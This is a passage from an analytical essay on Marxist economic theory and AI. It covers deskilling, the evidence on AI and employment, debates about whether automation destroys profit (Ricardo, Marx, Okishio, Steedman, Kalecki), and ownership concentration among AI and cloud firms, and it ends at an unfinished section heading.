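The support centre fits Harry Braverman's argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers collect skilled workers' knowledge and hand it back as instructions. He took his model from Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed workers' movements and prescribed the best way to do each job. Once managers do the planning, employers can hire cheaper workers to carry out the plans, and those workers find it harder to resist.

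The support centre results are evidence for only part of this. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents gained little and the quality of their work fell slightly. So knowledge did move from the best workers into a system the employer controlled. But the novices seem to have learned from it, since they kept some of their improvement during software outages.

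Other studies have found a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors' detection rate when working without AI fell from 28 per cent before it was introduced to 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. In a randomised trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), programmers who learned a new software library with an AI assistant then scored 50 per cent on a test, against 67 per cent for those who worked unaided.

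Neither study is direct evidence for Braverman's theory, which is about employers simplifying jobs to pay workers less and control them more. The Polish doctors simply got out of practice. Direct evidence would show that employers then downgraded the job, and it is harder to find than evidence of fading skills.

Later labour process theorists thought Braverman had treated workers as too passive and had romanticised craft work. Qin and Cheon trace how they revised his theory. Andrew Friedman distinguished direct control, in which managers supervise workers closely and leave them little discretion, from "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers some freedom and rely on their initiative. Richard Edwards described how control moved from the foreman's threats to the pace of the machine, and then to company rules and career ladders. A programmer who decides how to use an AI assistant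 has something like responsible autonomy.

In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), content moderators in Kenya describe software that counts their tasks per hour, errors and idle time, and say these scores affect shifts, bonuses and contract renewals. One moderator from Tigray, in Ethiopia, had to make quick decisions about ambiguous footage of the war there, and says errors cost him his bonus. Employers can also put workers "on the bench", suspending them without pay while they remain on call. In Edwards's terms, these workers face machine pacing but have no career ladder. The accounts come from workers who answered a call on messaging apps, so they cannot show how common such practices are.

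Software that allocates or monitors work is widespread. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms, published in 2025, 90 per cent of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79 per cent of European firms and 40 per cent of Japanese ones. But these figures include mild uses such as scheduling, and the respondents were managers.

### Ricardo, Marx and the reserve army

Economists have argued about machines and jobs for two centuries. David Ricardo, the English economist whose work Marx built on, first thought that machinery benefited everyone. He retracted that view in a chapter he added to his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1821, and used an example to explain why.

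An owner has £20,000 of capital, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to support his workers. One year he has half the workers build a machine. The other half produce goods worth £7,500, and he consumes £2,000 of this as his usual profit. That leaves £5,500 to employ people the following year. His capital is still £20,000, because the machine is worth £7,500, and he can make the same profit as before. But he now supports fewer than half as many workers.

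Ricardo named some things that might create new jobs, including wars and rich people hiring servants. Liu does not think these remove the threat of lasting technological unemployment from Ricardo's theory, and concludes that Ricardo saw it as very likely while Marx saw it as unlikely.

Marx wrote at length about the "industrial reserve army" of unemployed and half-employed people. Liu argues that this reserve army limits automation, because displaced workers compete for jobs and push wages down until hiring them for something becomes profitable. Individual displaced workers may never recover, and Marx wrote that the new openings benefit the people who come after them more than they benefit the displaced workers themselves.

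In the legal example, a firm will pay $100 a brief for the AI system because it saves $125 in wages. If laid-off lawyers bid pay down from $25 an hour to $18, the system saves only $90, and the firm goes back to hiring. Lower wages can bring jobs back this way only while the system is fairly expensive. If its price fell to $10 a brief, lawyers would have to work for less than $2 an hour to compete. Marx's argument is therefore less reassuring as AI gets cheaper and can do more kinds of work. If machines did everything, it would not even be clear where profit would come from in Marx's theory.

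The philosopher Katharina Nieswandt also thinks the profit motive makes mass job loss unlikely. A firm that halves the labour in its product can make twice as much of it, and idle workers are a resource that some other firm can profit from. This argument is weak on demand, because a law firm can only write twice as many briefs if clients want them, and Marx knew that owners often produce more than they can sell.

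In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), Aaron Benanav blames the shortage of good jobs on slow economic growth. Employment growth roughly equals output growth minus growth in output per worker. If output rises by 3 per cent a year and output per worker by 2 per cent, employment grows by 1 per cent. If both slow to 1 per cent, job growth stops, even though technology is advancing more slowly. Benanav traces the slowdown to the 1970s, when too many countries were building factories for the same markets. He expects it to lead to insecure, badly paid work more than to outright unemployment.

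### Jobs by occupation and age

Earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (Deranty and Corbin, 2022) cites the famous prediction that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation within two decades, and a study that found only 14 per cent of jobs highly automatable across 32 countries.

Liu's evidence on generative AI is mixed. Advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by 45 per cent between late 2022 and the end of 2023, but the American labour force grew by 4 million between the end of 2022 and September 2024. Neither figure is strong evidence of AI's effect on employment, because interest rates were rising while the advertisements fell, and the labour force includes unemployed people looking for work.

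In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data on millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. By July 2025, employment of software developers in that age group was nearly 20 per cent below its late-2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks, and were small or absent where they used it to help with their work.

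The end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain some of this, as Benanav's emphasis on weak growth would suggest. But the 13 per cent comes from comparisons within the same firms, so a general slump at technology companies cannot explain all of it.

In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records up to 2024 and found no effect larger than 1 per cent on earnings or hours. In the United States, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not systematically risen among the most exposed workers. They did find tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into those jobs.

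So far, the figures fit Marx and Nieswandt better than Ricardo, because the losses are real but limited to some groups. They also fit Marx's remark about who loses out, except that the losers are newcomers rather than workers already in the job. His prediction about wages fits less well, since Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that firms adjusted by employing fewer people and hardly changed pay.

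All these studies describe AI systems much weaker than current ones, and Ricardo's fear was about what happens after the machine is finished. Fewer entry-level jobs could also lead to a shortage of experienced workers later. A law firm that uses AI for the drafting its junior lawyers did saves money now and can hire senior lawyers trained at other firms, but if every firm does this, no firm will be training them.

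## Can AI produce profit without human labour?

A law firm that replaces its junior lawyers with AI saves their wages. In Marx's theory, it also stops buying their labour power, the only commodity that creates new value, and if every firm did the same, profit would disappear. Many economists, including some Marxists, think this conclusion is wrong.

### Why machines add no value

Marx holds that a machine passes on only its own value to the product. Wind, land and virgin forest take no labour to produce, so they pass on no value, however useful they are. If better machinery lets a spinner turn six times as much cotton into yarn, an hour of her work still adds only an hour's worth of new value, spread over six times as much yarn.

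Workers can add more than they cost because the wage and the amount of work are separate quantities. The chatbot worker, for example, is paid $200 and adds $400 in a day. One objection is that a machine can also bring in more than it costs, or nobody would buy one.

The best answer relies on competition. Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a robot whose lifetime output sells for more than the robot cost. Investors then build more of these robots, and the price of the output falls until the extra gain is gone. Ross thinks labour power is different because workers have nothing else to sell and must accept wages near subsistence. Companies also can't manufacture more workers when hiring them becomes profitable, which supports his argument.

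This argument doesn't fully support Ross's conclusion. Investors would stop building robots once robots earned the same return as other investments, which is usually well above zero. So competition explains why a machine doesn't bring in unusually high profits for long, but not where the ordinary profit comes from.

### The falling rate of profit

Marx measures an owner's return by the rate of profit, s/(c + v), which is surplus value divided by everything the owner has advanced. Dividing the top and bottom by v gives

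rate of profit = (s/v) / (c/v + 1).

The rate therefore rises with the rate of surplus value, s/v, and falls as the organic composition of capital, c/v, goes up.

Suppose surplus value equals wages, and an owner spends $80 on machines and materials and $20 on wages. Surplus value is $20, and the rate of profit is 20/100, or 20 per cent. After automation the owner spends $95 on machines and materials and $5 on wages. Surplus value is now $5 and the rate is 5 per cent. Each worker still produces a dollar of surplus value per dollar of wages, but the owner employs far fewer workers.

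*Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894 after Marx's death, gives a similar series of figures, in which wages and surplus value are each £100 and raising constant capital from £50 to £400 lowers the rate of profit from 66⅔ per cent to 20 per cent. Marx adds that total profit can grow while the rate falls. In another example, a capital of 6 million earns 2 million and a later capital of 18 million earns 3 million, so profit rises by half while the rate halves. Record profits at large companies are therefore compatible with his law of the falling rate of profit.

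Marx also wondered why the rate of profit had not fallen faster. In *Capital Vol. III Part III* he names several forces that counteract the fall, including longer hours, wages below the value of labour power, foreign trade and cheaper machinery. He thought exploiting workers harder could only delay the fall, because two people working twelve hours a day cannot do as much surplus labour as twenty-four people who each do two hours of it, even if the two could "live on air". In the automated example, workers add $10 of new value a day. If they worked for nothing, the owner would gain $10 on an outlay of $95, and the rate would still be only 10.5 per cent.

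Cheaper machinery has no such limit. If the $95 of machines and materials cost $20 instead, the owner would earn $5 on $25 and the rate of profit would return to 20 per cent. This matters for AI because the cost of automating a task tends to fall as the systems improve.

Zichen Song allows for falling costs in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*. Song's AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could eventually do nearly all human work. If AI does a share α of all tasks L, people do the remaining (1 − α)L. Each unit of their labour creates value φ and costs a wage w, so

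s = (φ − w)(1 − α)L.

As α approaches 1, surplus value approaches zero. Owners still have money invested in buildings and equipment, so the rate of profit approaches zero too, even if AI becomes almost free. Song also distinguishes what AI can do from what firms use it for, since adoption speeds up only when AI costs no more than the wages it replaces.

New kinds of work could prevent the collapse by increasing L. But if automation rose from half of all tasks to nine-tenths, total work would have to grow fivefold to keep the same number of people employed. Song assumes that only living labour creates value, so the model shows what follows from Marx's theory but is not evidence for it.

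### Milanovic's two sectors

Branko Milanovic, an economist who studies global inequality, thinks AI need not end profit even if Marx was right. His essay *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, which Jacobin republished in 2026, divides the economy into an automated sector and one that depends on human work, such as nursing, sport and fine cooking. Milanovic gives no figures, but his argument is easier to follow with some:

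| | Machines and materials (c) | Wages (v) | Surplus value produced (s) | Profit received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sector | 90 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Labour-intensive sector | 10 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Whole economy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If each sector kept the surplus value it produced, the automated sector would earn 10 per cent and the nursing and restaurant sector 90 per cent. Investors would move money into nursing and restaurants, making automated goods scarcer and more expensive, and care and meals cheaper, until both sectors earned the same rate. The whole economy produces 100 of surplus value on 200 of capital, so the shared rate is 50 per cent. The automated sector therefore receives 50, although its workers produced only 10.

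Only the rate of profit for the whole economy could be evidence against Marx's claim that profit comes from human labour. A single company with few workers can be profitable without contradicting it. The huge profits of Micron, the memory-chip maker, might come from labour in other industries or from a shortage of chips.

That rate depends on how much capital goes into each sector. If the automated sector grows to 190 of the 200 invested, with the same ratios as before, it produces 19 of surplus value and the labour-intensive sector produces 9. The total is 28 on 200 invested, or 14 per cent. The rate therefore falls unless labour-intensive work grows along with automation.

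Milanovic expects some demand for human labour to survive AI. He argues that thousands of teachers might lose their jobs to AI while demand grows for the few who are better than it, and that people would rather watch a human skater than an equally beautiful artificial one. Marx similarly wrote that displaced workers supply new industries, especially luxury ones, that start out with a lot of labour and little machinery. But he expected those industries to mechanise too.

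If AI becomes as good as the best teachers and nurses, Milanovic's second sector will depend on customers preferring humans simply because they are human. One reader of his essay replied that people who grow up with AI-made music and writing may not share that preference. The preference seems likely to last longer in care and live sport than in software or legal drafting, where few clients mind who did the work.

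### Machines that can do any human work

Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff devote the third chapter of *Inhuman Power* to AGI. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a long summary of the book, they begin with Marx's belief that only human beings labour. He thought that people, unlike animals, plan what they make and can turn to almost any kind of work. The three reply that an AGI could do this too. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, describes how they use AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to question whether creativity is uniquely human.

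The book argues that an AGI would create value only if it became a wage worker. A company that bought an AGI would own it like any other equipment, as fixed capital, the part of constant capital that lasts for years. To be a wage worker, the AGI would have to be a legal person who could sell its own labour power, and it would have to spend its wages on the electricity and computing power it needed to survive. Capitalism could then continue without people, and the book warns that humanity might become "outdated hardware".

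A company would seem to have little reason to turn a machine it owned into an employee it had to pay. If no company did, AGI would remain fixed capital, and its widespread use would eliminate profit, as in Song's result.

Ross reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a robot that can reproduce itself. It works ten hours a day, spending four on its own upkeep and reproduction and six making widgets. Since the robot costs nothing to replace, competition drives the price of widgets to zero. The owner has plenty of widgets but cannot sell them at a profit. Ross compares the robot to a slave, who in Marx's theory produces no surplus value because slaves earn no wage.

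In *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, Ian Wright (2021) defends Marx's claim that human labour is the ultimate cause of profit. As Ross describes the argument, people can work harder and find better methods, while machines do what their designers built them to do. Wright accepts that a sufficiently advanced AI could also create value. Ross objects that Marx never made this argument. In Marx's theory, only Einstein's paid job at the patent office could have contributed to anyone's profit, not the special relativity he worked out in his spare time.

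Villarreal (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams*, builds on Wright. He uses a test from *Classical Econophysics* (2009), which Wright co-wrote, for whether robots could replace human labour in general. To pass, robots would have to understand their surroundings, communicate, divide up tasks, plan together and deal with people as equivalents. Villarreal thinks such robots could create value, and that people would have to compete with machines that never sleep. Wages would then depend partly on the price of electricity and robot parts. Wright adds, however, that a newer model could make a machine obsolete and end its ability to create value.

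Ross would expect a robot workforce to eliminate profit, while Villarreal would expect it to be a large source of profit. The disagreement would not affect a firm's decision whether to buy the robots, because the robots would cut its costs either way.

In 2023 Villarreal guessed that these machines could arrive by 2040. In *Marxism in the Age of AI* (October 2026), he stands by that date. He points out that AI has since broken into real computer systems and solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. He concedes that the solutions mostly applied known techniques in new places, but says machines could do none of this a year earlier.

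The 2040 date now looks cautious for work at a computer, since AI systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Villarreal's definition covers all human work, and in 2023 he said that meeting it would also require dextrous, autonomous robots. Progress in mathematics and programming is weak evidence of when a robot will be able to rewire a house or lift a patient out of bed.

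### Is AI hype?

Villarreal wrote his essay partly against other left-wing writers. His main example is an autumn 2025 editorial in the American magazine *n+1*, which called AI "the weak, narrow, crude machine" and predicted that its progress would stall. In *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay for the AI publication Transformer, Kagan-Kans (2026) found similar views in *The Nation*, *The New Republic* and *The New York Review of Books*. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls AI "spicy autocomplete".

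Much of this goes back to the linguist Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models in 2021. She argues that a system trained only on the form of language, with no access to the things words refer to, cannot in principle learn what words mean. Kagan-Kans replies that predicting the next word across an enormous range of text may force a model to represent the world the text describes. He adds that developers now train models on much more than next-word prediction, including working through problems step by step.

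Bender's argument is about meaning and doesn't settle which jobs AI can do. If a model writes a brief that wins the case, the law firm has no reason to ask whether the model understood the law. The *n+1* editorial did make a prediction about capability, but it was wrong. Kagan-Kans notes that several much stronger models came out within weeks.

Kagan-Kans finds it strange that the same critics say both that bosses want to replace workers with AI and that AI cannot do the work. This is unfair to Doctorow, because an employer can replace good workers with something worse, as Cyrus McCormick did to get rid of the moulders' union. Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna instead predict that AI will make jobs worse without replacing the people in them.

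Some Marxists think AI is overrated. In *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology*, Lohmann (2026) calls the idea of reaching AGI by building ever larger models false propaganda. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff had already criticised the view that AI is overrated in 2019. They agreed that employers use talk of automation to intimidate workers, but thought that writers such as Astra Taylor, who stressed the hidden human labour behind AI, underestimated the technology.

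There are good reasons to distrust AI companies. Kagan-Kans quotes Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who does not think AI is mere autocomplete, on the industry's earlier enthusiasm for cryptocurrencies, which Bruenig considers useless for production. Chief executives also keep building technology that they warn could destroy the world. But Marx's theory gives no reason to think AI is weak. A Marxist can believe that AI writes perfect briefs but adds no value to them in Marx's sense. Villarreal thinks both that AGI is coming and that AI is in a financial bubble.

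### Okishio's theorem

In 1961 the economist Nobuo Okishio challenged Marx's theory that the rate of profit tends to fall, using Marx's own assumption that firms choose the cheapest method of production. Lyu (2025) states Okishio's theorem in *Fixed Capital, the Cost Criterion, and the Falling Rate of Profit*: if firms adopt a cost-cutting method and the real wage (the goods a worker's pay can buy) stays the same, the general rate of profit must rise.

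In an economy that grows only corn, the rate of profit can rise even as labour falls. Suppose owners plant 40 bushels of seed and pay workers another 40 bushels for 40 days' work. They harvest 100 bushels, so they make 20 on an outlay of 80, or 25 per cent. A new method then produces the same harvest with 60 bushels of seed and only 10 days' work. At the same daily wage, the outlay falls to 70 bushels, so profit rises to 30 bushels and the rate of profit to 43 per cent.

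The ratio of seed to wages has risen from 1 to 6, which by Marx's argument should have lowered the rate of profit. But corn now takes much less labour to grow, so workers spend less of each day producing the equivalent of their wage, and the rate of surplus value has risen from 50 to 300 per cent. In the example where the rate of profit fell from 20 to 5 per cent, the rate of surplus value stayed at 100 per cent. When productivity is rising, this can happen only if real wages rise too.

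If higher wages cause the rate of profit to fall, machines are not the cause, and Marx himself called the wage explanation absurd except in unusual cases. Reading Capital's *Chapter 13* notes that Marx's law of the falling rate of profit is controversial among Marxists, and that Michael Heinrich, a German scholar of Marx, rejects it. Heinrich objects that Marx never showed that the organic composition of capital must rise faster than the rate of surplus value.

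Lyu tries to defend Marx's law that the rate of profit tends to fall by looking at machines that last for years. Suppose firms earn 20 per cent, and a new machine costs $100, wears out by $10 a year and saves $20 a year in wages. Yearly operating costs fall by $10, so in Lyu's model the firm buys it. But the machine returns only 10 per cent a year, and when every firm has one, the general rate of profit falls. A firm that could earn 20 per cent elsewhere wouldn't buy it, though. Earlier economists who added lasting machinery to Okishio's theorem in effect counted the return on capital as a cost, and they found that the rate of profit still rises. Lyu replies, correctly, that Marx and modern accountants both leave that return out of operating cost, but investors still consider it when deciding what to buy.

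The temporal reading of Marx, which the American economist Andrew Kliman defends, is a stronger reply. On this reading, firms buy their inputs before they sell their output, and new technology makes the output cheaper in between. In the corn economy, a bushel at first contains two-thirds of a day's labour. The owners who adopt the new method advance 70 bushels for seed and labour, worth about 46.7 days' labour at that value. The harvest contains 40 days' labour from the seed and 10 days of new work, or 50 in total. The profit is about 3.3 days, so the rate of profit falls from 25 per cent to 7 per cent.

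Measured in bushels, the same owners have made a 43 per cent profit. Both calculations are correct, so the question is which one matters to investors. The temporal rate resembles the return of a company that buys chips just before cheaper ones arrive. If the production method then stayed the same, the temporal rate would climb towards 43 per cent as prices settled. The profit rate therefore keeps falling only if innovation continues, which Marx expected of capitalism.

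### Is labour special?

The figures of 25 and 43 per cent were calculated directly from bushels of corn, without counting the labour the corn contained. The British economist Ian Steedman made this point about whole economies in *Marx after Sraffa* (1977). Prices and the rate of profit can be calculated directly from the physical inputs each industry uses and the goods workers receive, so there is no need to work out labour values first.

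Steedman also thought that Marx's conversion of values into prices was inconsistent. The table for Milanovic's argument has this problem, because it changes the prices of what the two sectors sell but not the prices of what they buy. Firms in the labour-intensive sector would have to pay more for automated equipment than its value. Correcting for this generally gives a different rate of profit from Marx's formula. Defenders of the temporal reading answer that c and v are the sums firms actually paid, so they need no correction.

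Steedman's method yields a positive rate of profit even without human labour. Suppose robots take over the corn farms, and the owners employ no one and need 65 bushels a year for seed and upkeep. The harvest is still 100 bushels, so they make a profit of 35 bushels on 65, or 54 per cent. Corn now contains no human labour, so its value in Marx's sense is zero.

Ross would say that competition makes the corn worthless in exchange, as it did the widgets. The corn would become worthless compared with anything people still made. But if robots made everything, owners could trade corn for steel at a price that reflected how much of each good it took to produce the other, and still end each year with more than they started with. Land or electricity would eventually run short, and their owners could charge rent.

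The American economist John Roemer argued against the idea that labour is special. In the original corn economy, the owners use up 80 bushels, counting seed and wages, to get 100. A theorist could say that corn is exploited, since producing a bushel takes less than a bushel of corn. The same is true of oil, steel or any other good that the whole economy needs. Roemer thought exploitation came from unequal ownership of productive property, and that it could exist even if nobody worked for a wage.

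Marxists reasonably reply that only workers, unlike inputs such as corn, can strike, dispute their pay or refuse to work faster, so the size of the surplus depends partly on a conflict between people. This is a good reason to study the workplace, but it doesn't show that labour time determines prices or that profit must disappear without workers.

### Kalecki and the missing customers

Milanovic has another argument against full automation, which doesn't depend on Marx's theory of value. He asks who would buy firms' products if firms paid no wages, and concludes that profit would fall to about zero unless governments redistributed a great deal of money to people without work.

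In a comment under the essay, Villarreal replied with an equation from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. In an economy without government or foreign trade, all income is either wages or profits, and all spending is consumption or investment. If workers spend everything they earn, wages and workers' consumption cancel out, which leaves

profits = capitalists' consumption + investment.

If wages are zero and owners spend $60 billion on new machines and $40 billion on yachts and mansions, firms as a group receive $100 billion in profit. Firms can make this profit without selling to workers because the owners buy from each other's firms. Total profit falls only if the owners spend less.

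Kalecki's equation answers the point about demand but doesn't show that owners would go on spending. They would have to keep building factories mainly to supply other factories and their own households. Marx thought capitalism already tended this way, writing that under it "production is only production for capital". A value theorist could accept the equation and say that these profits no longer measure surplus value, but by then the owners would have all the goods and the dispute would be about terminology.

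### What survives without the labour theory of value

The objections to the labour theory of value are stronger than the replies. Economists can calculate profit without the theory, and the corn farm with no workers still makes a profit. The temporal reading may clear Marx of contradicting himself, but that would not show that his theory is true.

Most of the Marxist critique of AI doesn't depend on the labour theory of value. Competition would push firms to adopt AI even if the theory were false, and the claim that firms neglect safety or privacy when these reduce profit is about incentives. As Deranty and Corbin describe it, Katharina Nieswandt's argument that mass job losses are unlikely rests on private ownership of the means of production and the profit motive. It draws on G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's theory of history but rejected the labour theory of value. Even Ross,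 who defends the labour theory of value, says people can recognise without it that owners take the profits while workers do not share in them.

Cohen defended the charge of exploitation in a different form. He argued that workers make the product, whatever determines its price, and that owners take part of it without working for it. This argument still applies to the data workers in Nairobi, although it gives no way to measure how much of their work their clients receive for nothing. It would not apply to a factory without workers. There a Marxist would have to object, as Roemer did, to the factory being owned by only a few people.

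The claim that automation must eventually destroy profit does not hold. Explanations of economic crises that depend on a falling rate of profit also lose their basis, though those based on weak demand or too much investment do not. This undermines the hope of some Marxists that AI will bring down capitalism by itself. Profit without human labour would also weaken workers' position. Micron's employees in Taiwan could demand a share of its profits because the factories needed them, but a strike would have no effect on a company that could make chips without workers.

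## Who ends up owning the wealth AI creates?

Workers share in an industry's profits by bargaining over wages, but people who own part of a company collect their share whether or not the company needs their labour. If AI weakens workers' bargaining position, who owns the companies matters more. Marx expected ownership to pass into fewer and fewer hands through two processes he called concentration and centralisation.

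### Concentration and centralisation

Concentration happens when a firm grows by reinvesting its profit. Centralisation happens when existing firms merge or a strong firm takes over a weak one. Suppose the cloud industry consists of ten companies with $10 billion of capital each. If each reinvests $1 billion, each grows by a tenth and still has a tenth of the industry's capital. If two of them then merge, the new company has a fifth, although the industry's total capital is unchanged.

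Marx thought concentration was slow and partly offset by new firms and the splitting of old ones, but that centralisation could be fast. He wrote that the world would still be without railways if it had waited for a few individual capitals to grow large enough to build one, whereas joint-stock companies built them almost at once by pooling money. He thought competition and credit both favoured the largest firms.

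The chip industry mostly shows concentration. Nvidia, which by most estimates sold more than 80 per cent of AI chips in 2025, got there mainly by expanding its own business. Its biggest attempt at centralisation failed in 2022, when it dropped its bid for the British chip designer Arm after regulators objected. Demand has since grown. Roytburg (2026) reports in *'I don't think there's a floor'* that American net imports of the large computers used as AI servers rose from about $50 billion a year until 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026.

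In cloud computing, too, the leading firms have grown mainly by building. Amazon said in February 2026 that it would invest about $200 billion that year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to invest at least $175 billion. Few newcomers could raise such sums. Cecilia Rikap, in *Intellectual monopolization*, puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over 65 per cent of the world market, and Synergy Research Group's figures for the third quarter of 2025 give 62 per cent. But the few firms in an industry almost closed to outsiders can still compete with each other. Amazon's share fell from more than a third in 2018 to 29 per cent in 2025 because Microsoft and Google grew faster.

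Centralisation among developers of the most advanced models often stops short of a takeover. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, but large companies have since tended to buy stakes instead. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. Amazon and Google both own parts of Anthropic, and Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which organises data labelling. These stakes give the investors a claim on profits, but the developers still compete with one another and sometimes with their own investors. People who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, which is an example of the splitting Marx described.

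### Rikap's theory of intellectual monopoly

Large technology companies can also gain control of research done partly or wholly by others, without buying it. In *From global value chains to corporate production and innovation systems*, Rikap calls such firms intellectual monopolies and argues that they can plan parts of the economy beyond the assets they legally own.

Rikap and Lundvall (2020), in *Big Tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development*, describe how Google, Amazon and Microsoft profit from knowledge that others help produce. Each company gets universities, start-ups and volunteer programmers to work on parts of a problem. The company sets the general direction, while the outsiders bear much of the risk that their part leads nowhere. It then combines their results with its own research and turns them into assets it can own or keep secret, such as patents, software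 and data. These assets bring in rent, which is income from controlling something other people need. The company spends some of the rent on further research and uses its data to help decide what to look for. Amazon, for example, used its cloud business to spot promising start-ups among its customers.

Outsiders who contribute to tech companies' products often get little in return. Rikap and Lundvall cite reporting that Amazon funded 49 of more than 800 applications in one round of research grants, and that academics with such funding do not usually share in the profits from products based on their work. In October 2018, Microsoft's code editor had 19,000 contributors on the software platform GitHub, while Microsoft had only 7,700 registered developers there.

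Rikap and Lundvall's main evidence compares scientific papers, which list everyone who took part, with patents, which list the owners.

| | Papers up to 2019 | Papers with outside co-authors | Patents up to 2017 | Patents with a co-owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 824 | 87.3% | 10,063 | 0.1% |
| Microsoft | 17,405 | 78.3% | 76,109 | 0.2% |
| Google | 6,447 | 82.3% | 25,538 | 0.3% |

The 2020 article counts almost 2,400 organisations among Google's co-authors, and Rikap and Lundvall's 2021 book, *The Digital Innovation Race*, counts 3,397. Google co-owned only 65 of its patents with another organisation. Stanford was the only university among the co-owners, with three patents.

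These figures are good evidence that Google's research partners rarely have a legal say in how it uses its patents, but they don't show that the patents came out of the joint research. For example, Google could write papers on translation with a university and patent a cooling system that its own engineers designed. To show that a company took knowledge from its partners, a study would have to match specific patents with joint papers, then do the same for firms that aren't considered monopolies and compare the results.

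There are also ordinary reasons to avoid sharing a patent. Under American law, each co-owner can normally use or license it without asking or paying the others, so universities and companies often prefer to have one owner and a licence. Stanford owned the patent on PageRank, the ranking method behind Google's search engine. It licensed the patent to Google in exchange for shares, which it later sold for $336 million, a payment that a count of co-owned patents would not include.

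Knowledge also flows out of these companies. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Google had applied for a patent, but that did not stop rivals from using the design. Rikap and Lundvall acknowledge that patents do not capture all the returns to innovation. Their theory is more convincing about data and computing power, which competitors can't copy from a published paper.

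### Is this still capitalism?

Some left-wing writers think rent has become so important that capitalism is turning into something else. The best known is Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister and the author of *Technofeudalism* (2023). He argues that rent has displaced profit as the system's driving force, and that the owners of "cloud capital", the networked machines and algorithms that steer what people do, have replaced markets with private platforms. In his view, a seller on Amazon pays for access to customers much as a vassal paid a lord for land, and users work for nothing by supplying data.

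Lovink (2024), in *Technofeudalism reviewed by Geert Lovink*, notes that others had already made similar arguments. The political theorist Jodi Dean wrote in 2020 that force and expropriation had grown so strong that it no longer made sense to imagine people meeting as free and equal in the labour market. The French economist Cédric Durand argued that digital firms increasingly make money by capturing value from people who depend on them rather than by producing more.

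In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), the writer Evgeny Morozov rejects the comparison with feudalism. He blames its popularity on the left's "intellectual weakness", because it suggests that technology companies are lazy landlords who contribute nothing to production. He thinks they invest and produce on a huge scale, and that capitalists have always used dispossession alongside wage labour. Durand called this critique "salutary" in his reply, *Scouting Capital's Frontiers* (2022), but kept to his position. Another writer Morozov criticised defended the comparison in New Left Review's *Same as it ever was*, citing long stagnation and the growth of a sector of servants.

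In the legal example, the first firm to use AI made $55 for each hour of work instead of $25, until its rivals copied it. If rivals couldn't copy it, the extra $30 would become a lasting rent, but the firm would still hire lawyers for wages and sell briefs for money. Marx analysed rent and monopoly as parts of capitalism, so a lot of rent isn't enough to show that capitalism has ended.

The feudal picture fits AI developers poorly in other ways. Most peasants could not legally leave their lord, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another in a minute. A lord could also live off his land for decades without improving it, while an AI company that stopped investing would fall behind within months. The feudal picture fits app stores better. As Rikap and Lundvall describe it, app developers pay the costs of making Android apps, while Google controls which apps it sells and takes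 a fee.

Nick Srnicek's *Silicon Empires* (2026) describes AI firms as still competing over where the profits will be. According to Public Seminar's review (2026), Amazon has an "infrastructure strategy" of collecting cloud rents from as many customers as possible, OpenAI tries to attract many users with the most advanced models, and Google builds tools for particular industries. The companies also want different policies from governments, with Nvidia favouring open trade because it sells chips abroad, while start-ups such as OpenAI want to restrict foreign access to chips. Srnicek treats the present as a period of transition whose outcome is open. Governments can also overrule the companies, as China did when it blocked the payments firm Ant Group's $34 billion share sale.

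The French economist Frédéric Lordon worries that people who blame techno-feudalism will try to get rid of this version of capitalism and leave capitalism itself alone, as Durand (2025) reports in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*. Nick Dyer-Witheford and Alessandra Mularoni similarly reject the arguments of Varoufakis and Dean, according to Sansom (2026) in *Cole Sansom reviews Cybernetic Circulation Complex*. Sansom notes that seven technology companies made up almost a third of the value of the American stock market in January 2026. This concentration is remarkable, but it does not by itself show that capitalism has ended, because share prices depend on expected profits and joint-stock companies already existed in Marx's time.

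### Labour's share of income

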